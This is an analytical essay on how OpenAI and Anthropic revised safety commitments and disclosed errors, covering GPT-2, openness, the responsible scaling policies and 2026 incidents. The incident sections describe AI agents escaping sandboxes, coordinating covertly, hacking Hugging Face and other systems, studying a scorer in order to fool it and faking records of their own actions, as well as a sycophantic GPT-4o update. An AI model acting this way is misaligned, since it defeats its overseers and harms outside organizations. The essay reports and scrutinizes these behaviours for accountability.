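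The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In February, OpenAI's stated reasons were spam, fake news and impersonation by a model that already existed, and it did not mention a sudden leap. But his account is also too simple, because OpenAI did not announce a staged release until May. OpenAI was also partly practicing for stronger systems, which doesn't require any belief about how suddenly they will arrive. Its February announcement quoted its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, which predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and described GPT-2 as possibly the "early beginnings" of this.

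OpenAI risked little with this admission, which described a mistaken outlook rather than a particular decision and named nobody harmed by the delay. Five of the seven people who signed the February 2019 announcement had also left the company: Brundage, Ilya Sutskever, and the Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. OpenAI benefited from calling its past caution excessive, since it was then being criticized for putting products before safety. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Nolan that the company seemed to be justifying in advance a departure from its earlier standards.

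### Openness as a founding promise

GPT-2 was an argument about one model. The larger reversal concerns the word "open" in OpenAI's name.

In OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015, Sutskever and his co-founders wrote that they wanted to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and would "freely collaborate" with others. Many researchers took this as a promise to share, though neither phrase commits OpenAI to publishing every model. Elon Musk, another founder, told Sam Altman while they were drafting the announcement that its whole point was to attract talented people.

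Less than a month later, on January 2, 2016, Sutskever emailed the other founders about an article on "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI system could very quickly become far more capable than people. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, giving everything away would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. It would therefore make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to its goal. He thought "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

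The public did not see this exchange for eight years. OpenAI did warn in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less, but it gave safety and security as the reasons and did not say that some of its founders had expected this from the start.

### "We were wrong"

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page report that left out the model's size, hardware, training method and the contents of its training data. It gave competition and safety as the reasons. The day after the launch, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Sutskever, by then chief scientist, why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and he expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" within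 a few years.

Organizations seldom admit error this bluntly, and he spoke for OpenAI as a whole. But earlier in the interview he had said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping GPT-4's details secret. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a long time to build and many companies wanted to build the same thing, but when he explained the general change of policy, he gave only the safety argument. His admission therefore explains why a lab might one day need to keep its methods secret, but not OpenAI's main reason for secrecy at the time.

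Critics suggested that OpenAI may also have kept its training data secret because of the legal risk over copyright. Developers train language models on text from the internet, some of it copyrighted, and several companies were already being sued for this. Sutskever said that OpenAI kept the data secret because it is a form of technology. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

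The secrecy hurt outside researchers. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic pointed out that people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail without knowing its training data. He compared the model to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that the argument had "merit" and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this reason. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not think individual companies should be making such decisions.

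### The email and the admission

The 2016 email became public because Musk sued OpenAI, claiming it had abandoned its mission. On March 5, 2024, OpenAI (2024) answered with a post that quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that Musk understood that "the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI".

In the body of that post, OpenAI cut Sutskever's parenthetical remark that sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI also published copies of the emails and VentureBeat printed the sentence in full. But the missing words were awkward because they imply that one of the founders valued openness partly as a way to hire people and expected it to be temporary, at a time when recruits were reading the founding announcement.

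The email considerably weakens Sutskever's 2023 admission, because OpenAI shared its work for a few years and then stopped, as he had planned. By March 2023 seven years had passed, which is a reasonable reading of "medium term". If OpenAI did something wrong, it was letting the public believe in a lasting commitment that at least two of its founders did not hold.

Sutskever did not mention in the 2023 interview that he had foreseen the change, so readers who knew only the interview would have thought that OpenAI had learned something new. By "we" he may have meant OpenAI, where many staff may really have believed in openness and later changed their minds. He may also have come to think that sharing everything was a bad idea even in the early years.

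His explanation is harder to accept because he also co-wrote the 2024 post. In 2023 he said OpenAI had been wrong to be open, and within a year the post said it had never meant to share everything. Each account was useful when he gave it. Admitting error in 2023 closed off questions about GPT-4, but doing so again in 2024 might have helped Musk, who needed to show that OpenAI had departed from what its founders agreed.

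### "The wrong side of history"

On January 31, 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing it. He personally thought that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

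Altman made the remark just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of a model that performed close to OpenAI's best. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) presented it as a response to that release. In the same session, Altman said that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have "less of a lead", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. A company gains less from secrecy as its lead shrinks, and once a competitor gives away a comparable model, a company that shares nothing may lose the developers who build on free models.

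Altman conceded less than Sutskever had. He did not say which decision had been wrong, what had caused it or whom it had hurt, and he was giving a personal opinion that did not bind the company. Still, his Reddit reply had more effect than one might expect. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which anyone could download, run and modify.

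| Date | Who spoke | Account of openness | OpenAI's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever, in private | Right for now, to be reduced later | A new nonprofit was hiring researchers |
| March 2023 | Sutskever, to a reporter | OpenAI had been wrong | Competitors wanted to copy GPT-4 |
| March 2024 | Sutskever, Altman and three colleagues | The mission never required open-sourcing AGI | Musk was suing |
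| January 2025 | Altman, for himself | OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history | DeepSeek had released a strong open model |

Sutskever's 2023 statement and Altman's 2025 statement do not quite contradict each other, because Sutskever objected to giving away extremely powerful AI, and a company can agree with him while publishing weaker models. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2025, when it published weaker models and kept GPT-5, launched the same week, on its own servers. But neither man described such a compromise. Sutskever said that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise", and Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history in keeping its weights to itself for years.

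In each case OpenAI's interests had shifted before its leaders said the old policy was wrong. Neither admission is good evidence of unusual honesty, because the leaders gave up nothing OpenAI still wanted. They may still have been sincere, since people often notice a policy's flaws once it stops benefiting them. An admission in 2021, when nobody was pressing OpenAI to publish GPT-3's weights, would have been stronger evidence of honesty.

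### Restricted release in 2026

OpenAI has since gone back to withholding some model capabilities, for reasons similar to those of 2019. On September 1, 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. The release began two days later with selected organizations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

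In 2019 OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model and published smaller versions. With Astra, it sells access to most of the model's abilities but refuses requests that involve advanced hacking. It can restrict the model this way only because the model stays on its own systems. If it had published the weights, others could have retrained the model to stop refusing, as the Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI wrote in its March 2025 post that anyone sharing a capable model's weights should consider how a malicious user might modify the model.

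The evidence of danger is also much stronger than in 2019, when OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text. Before Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 percent. Calling a model dangerous still advertises it, but in this case readers don't have to rely on the lab's word alone.

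OpenAI can fairly say that none of this contradicts what it wrote in 2025. In the post that called its treatment of GPT-2 outsized caution, it also said that it might limit future models to trusted users or controlled settings. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published shortly before GPT-4, had already said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. The restrictions on Astra are therefore better described as an exception that OpenAI had allowed for than as a reversal. But they make the 2025 verdict on GPT-2 look hasty, because within eighteen months OpenAI again needed a practice it had attributed to outdated thinking.

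OpenAI has gone further with the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In another case that year, OpenAI paused even its own staff's use of a new model after incidents.

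OpenAI announced its GPT-2 decision directly to the public, explained its reasons and doubts, and said when it would next report. People still disagree about whether that decision was right. Most people learned of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision from a newspaper. Unless OpenAI publishes the tests, outsiders will have much less evidence to assess any later claim by the company that this caution was excessive too.

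## Safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote

OpenAI decided what to do about GPT-2 before it had general rules for dangerous models. By the end of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published such rules, which they have since changed. Typically a company publishes a commitment, keeps part of it, finds the rest awkward and revises it. The company may describe the change as correcting a mistake, learning from experience or responding to competitors, or it may not mention the change at all.

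Anthropic makes it fairly easy to compare versions of its safety policy. Its policy page links to every earlier version and dates each change (Anthropic, 2026). It also links to marked-up copies for four of the seven revisions up to May 2026, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most.

### The 2023 pledge and the lapses of 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank because it did not yet know what models would be able to do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models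 that could cause catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it said it was maintaining that commitment. It also reported that it had reviewed its compliance and found four places where it had fallen short of the letter of the policy.

| Subject | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
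| Tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Tests of autonomy | Replaced the specified placeholder tasks without updating the policy | Removed an ambiguity about whether it had to |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps |
| A safety margin for a sixfold scale-up | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish it | Settled for informal estimates |

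The third lapse matters most because the whole policy depended on noticing when a model had become dangerous, and a model can look weaker than it is when tested without techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated any model and judged that all four lapses posed "minimal risk", but it cited no outside opinion on that point.

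In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule it had broken, which can be the right response. It said that a three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and that is a real fault in a rule. But missing a deadline by three days is a weak reason to extend the interval by three months, and readers have only Anthropic's word that the tests improved.

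Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. On its policy page, Anthropic called this revision minor and mentioned only the replacement commitment. The changelog at the back of the policy records that it dropped the old promise. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant for came mainly from large numbers of users, not from theft by a few employees. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month, so it relaxed both rules at about the time they would have started to constrain it.

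### What version 3.0 removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In place of that pledge, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

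| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | It lacks safeguards that keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable | It is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or all its close competitors can make that argument and it does not match them |
| When the delay ends | The safeguards are in place | The argument is strong enough, Anthropic has matched its competitors, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
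| A close competitor with weak safeguards | Does not change the duty, though Anthropic could revise the policy | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |
| The strictest safeguards | Anthropic requires them of itself | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry |

The third row is the most important. It covers a careful developer facing careless rivals, which is the situation in which the new policy binds Anthropic least. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. That slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic only dropped its promise to stop and did not say it would continue. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit,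 and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) said it would "strongly consider" doing so.

The new policy replaces the old one's requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The first two goals it reported meeting were modest. It had to launch some ambitious security research projects and complete an internal report on data retention. It later reported meeting a harder one. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out in February to build a method of attacking its own safeguards that would find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It declared success in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programs it had run from April to September. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the goal was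 specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was about competition. It said that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, the developer that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results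 were still unclear. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the safeguards that the higher levels called for might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, an American research institute, which called security good enough to keep out the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

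Another reason for the rewrite was Anthropic's own incentives. A company that must stop when it declares a threshold crossed has a motive not to declare it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, treats this as one of the company's two main justifications. The argument is awkward for Anthropic because it implies that the company might not have applied its own rule honestly.

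Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and rewrote the text before any model reached those levels. It deserves credit for that, since outsiders would have had a much harder time noticing if it had quietly weakened the undefined levels.

Anthropic wrote that parts of its plan "have not panned out", but it did not say that making the 2023 pledge had been a mistake. Whether it was one depends on what the company could have known at the time. It could hardly have predicted how ambiguous the biology tests would be. It had more reason to expect competition to be a problem, because it had competitors when it wrote the pledge and had allowed for the possibility that they would not follow its example.

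### Karnofsky's explanation and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, explained the change in a long post published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He stated that the views were his own and that he expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had included a warning from the start that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

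Karnofsky went further than the company. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he holds that the earlier strategy of specific commitments was itself an error and that public goals are better. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so he was criticizing other people's decision, which was probably easier. It also means that his post includes no expression of regret from anyone who made the pledge.

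Some readers thought Karnofsky's defense was irrelevant because of what other Anthropic employees had told them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled that in almost every conversation he'd had about the policy, Anthropic staff called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found clear and consistent. A second commenter disputed that exception, noting that Karnofsky had once written a report in favor of if-then commitments.

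Mowshowitz mainly complained that people had relied on the pledge when making important decisions, and that Anthropic had now broken it. He gave the company some credit for saying so in advance. In a second post, he described version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it and outsiders have to trust its judgement. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had argued that if Anthropic did not follow its own recommendations even while in the lead, its experiment in governing itself would largely have failed.

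Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. On the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's first post, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

The underlying disagreement is whether a pause by one company would do any good. If it would only let someone worse take the lead, the old pledge was unwise and Anthropic was right to drop it, though it still owed something to those who had relied on it. If a pause might have persuaded other companies to stop or governments to step in, Anthropic gave up its best means of persuasion before trying it.

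### The threshold of November 2026

The first serious case under the new rules came within nine months. It concerned the threshold for automated research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. Anthropic changed its definition of this threshold three times in 2026.

In February, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of past progress into one. In April it explained that it meant the pace of improvement in AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, since doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic said on its web page that the April edits did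 not significantly change the substance of the policy, but it wrote in the changelog that this edit involved "some substantive changes".

On July 8 Anthropic narrowed the definition again. The new version excluded cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is not a sign of that.

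METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then examined a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to two. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra, who had found the flaw in 80,000 Hours' figures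 and now works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and thought that the models had crossed it, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the prospectus it filed before selling shares. Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author but links to the filings it quotes, compared three versions of the prospectus. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, judging by its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

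The lag was short, at most about a week if the November 2 filing was up to date. But the people the safety policy is meant to protect had to read a share prospectus to learn of it. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration is also more candid than much of what it has published about the policy, possibly because investors can sue and readers of a voluntary policy usually cannot.

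Under the old pledge, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model past such a threshold without safeguards beyond ASL-3. The new policy instead sets out plans, which include logging all critical AI development and publishing risk reports for outside review. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause is close to what the old pledge would have required, and it counts against the critics who expected Anthropic to do nothing once it was free to choose. But the old pledge also covered training and was tied to a condition, whereas Anthropic can end the pause whenever it judges that enough has changed.

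### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving the promised share.

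OpenAI could have replied that the four years were not up, but at the time Altman only agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer he wrote that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the previous July, to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". But the original promise was to one research program on a specific problem. Safety work across a company can include testing products before launch and filtering abuse, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. Anthropic at least published its old and new texts side by side, whereas Altman presented the new promise as the old one. A reader who had not kept the 2023 announcement would have had no reason to doubt him.

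### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated each model from low to critical in four areas of risk and said it would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework around two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's categories and said it would handle that risk through its other policies.

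The new framework also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. This provision came ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0 and is narrower in one way, because OpenAI kept its requirements as the default, while Anthropic turned its strictest ones into recommendations for everyone.

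OpenAI published a list of changes to its safety policy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the list did not mention that the company no longer generally required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models. The change may have been defensible, since fine-tuning does not always make a model more dangerous, but a list that omits a relaxed rule misleads readers who rely on it.

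### Correcting an error and abandoning a promise

| | Anthropic's lapses, 2024 | Anthropic's pledge, 2026 | OpenAI's computing pledge | OpenAI's framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the error specific? | Yes | The change is, but Anthropic does not call it an error | No admission | Mostly, with one change left out |
| A cause in its own conduct? | Partly, along with unclear rules | Mainly competitors, politics and immature tests | None given | None given |
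| Those harmed? | None named | None named | None named | None named |
| Size? | Three days for one, "minimal" risk for all | None given | None given | None given |
| Disclosure lag | Unknown, at most 13 months | None, published as it took effect | Outsiders reported it first | None for the changes listed |

None of the four names anyone who was harmed, but Mowshowitz's complaint suggests that in Anthropic's case those harmed might be people who took a job, gave support or argued for a law because they believed the pledge.

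One way to tell whether a company has corrected an error or abandoned a promise is to look at the purpose of the old rule. If the old rule served that purpose badly and the new one serves it better, the company has made a correction. Anthropic's clearer definition of accelerating progress is a reasonable example, since the February wording could have meant two quite different things. If the old rule would have served its purpose but the company no longer wants to be bound by it, the company has abandoned a promise, however good its reasons. The 2023 pledge was meant to stop Anthropic from going ahead without adequate safeguards, and it was most likely to matter when competitors gave the company a reason to go ahead anyway.

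The timing of a change also matters, because a company has a motive to find a flaw in a rule that is about to work against its interests. The direction of the change matters too, though not every relaxation is suspect. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all its regular-clearance staff the unredacted version of each risk report and guaranteed it to at least 200 employees instead. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material, which is plausible for a company with valuable secrets. But in version 3.0 it had presented that wide readership as a safeguard, because many employees would be able to object if the public version misled people. The new rule protects the secrets better but leaves fewer employees able to object.

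## What AI labs admitted after incidents and exposures

Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to publish their rewritten safety policies. A lab has less control over the timing after something goes wrong, because the people it harmed, a journalist or a government agency may speak first. Outsiders can also check the lab's account against these other accounts.

The table covers nine cases. The brackets show how long the lab took to tell the public after it noticed the problem, as a range where only the month is known. This excludes the time before the lab noticed, which was sometimes much longer.

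| What happened | Lab learned | Told those affected | Told the public (lag) | Who disclosed first | What the lab conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened the shares of staff who would not promise to stay silent | About April 2024 | Late May 2024 | May 18, 2024 (about a month) | Vox | The clause should never have existed |
| An update to GPT-4o flattered users | By April 27, 2025 | With the public | By April 29, 2025 (two days at most) | Users | Launching it was "the wrong call" |
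| OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face | July 20, 2026, with warnings from late May | July 20 | July 21 (one day, but up to three months for the warnings) | Hugging Face | It should have responded sooner |
| Claude models broke into three organizations' systems from April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | July 27, with one not yet reached on July 30 | July 30 (six days) | Anthropic | It could have caught the problem sooner |
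| Claude Mythos 5 acted without permission online in a UK government test | No firm date | No firm date | Discussed on August 31, 2026 (lag unclear) | UK AI Security Institute | The model's behavior was partly at fault |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 | August 2026 | By September 9 | September 9 (9 to 39 days) | Anthropic | It had searched too hastily |
| OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites | No firm date | No firm date | Early September 2026 (lag unclear) | Reuters | It pointed to the lack of a reporting standard |
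| An incident in a Google test in May 2026 | No firm date | No firm date | September 2026 (lag unclear) | The press | It confirmed the test |
| OpenAI agents entered an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 | August 2026 | September 10 (10 to 40 days) | By October 6 (lag unclear) | Unclear | "Not good enough", in the words used at a hearing |

### Two admissions under pressure

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI expected departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a day, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI such powers. His apology was quick and specific,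 but the documents cast doubt on his claim that he had not known, which was the part hardest for outsiders to check.

OpenAI also said that its staff had noticed the clause about a month earlier and begun changing the paperwork. It was correcting the error quietly while people who had already signed still thought the promise bound them. Within days of the story, OpenAI released most former employees from that promise. The clause had discouraged people who knew about it from speaking, which probably helps explain why the public learned of it so late.

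On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of the new version flattering them and praising foolish plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post on April 29, it explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. In a second post on May 2, it disclosed that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but it went ahead because the test scores looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. It also acknowledged that it had no specific test for flattery.

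Users forced OpenAI to admit that the model was sycophantic, but outsiders did not know that testers had doubts, and OpenAI volunteered this most damaging fact. An admission can be partly forced and partly voluntary when outsiders expose what happened and the organization decides how much to say about why.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents had hacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is also mixed. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well a model can attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

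Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about its own network led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and the companies realized that they might be investigating the same attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favorite detail of the story.

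OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility a day later. In that first post, OpenAI (2026) described the incident as unprecedented and named the models involved, except for an unreleased one. It did not mention that its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. A week later it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests.

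Critics had dated the first escapes to May but had not established when OpenAI's staff learned of them. OpenAI disclosed this on August 26 in a technical report and a shorter post. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through such a board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access to it. It repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest.

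OpenAI's staff had described some of the earlier activity at Black Hat, a security conference, on August 5, but the full report came three months after the team's observation in late May. The company deserves credit for publishing what its on-call staff advised on June 27, which nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise have known.

OpenAI did not explain the advice. It wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. That is plausible in a large company, but it means what responders had worked out on June 27 either did not reach those leaders or did not alarm them. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

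The company also worded its main concession in two ways on the same day. The technical report said that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said they "should have". Only the second wording admits an error. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

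Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents and did not respond when she asked about this. She also found OpenAI's 37-page report less technical than the one Hugging Face released on July 29, which contained code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems. That comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which put some of its most vivid evidence, including messages between the agents, in the shorter post.

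### What the independent investigators could see

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine part of the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They worked at the company's premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

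Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding one another. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its August post, OpenAI described much the same thing and added that the effort was pointless because its own version of the scorer did not make that check. But OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident in that post.

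Studying the scorer in order to fool it is more serious than stealing answers, because the agent is trying to defeat the people supervising the test and not just cheating on it, even if its only aim is a better score. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained commands that agents had successfully faked, all in small trials. OpenAI's post lists four patterns of bad behavior behind the incident but does not include tampering with records.

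OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. It agreed to seven questions, including one it had added about whether the test's design contributed to the agents' behavior. It could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, though they were free to describe the arrangement's terms. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerned how the main model was trained. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

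The researchers acknowledged how much their findings depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The original plan was for a two-day visit. In their first two visits, they had about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records chosen by a broader search, and they say each return visit led them to expand and revise their report significantly. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents too readily, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

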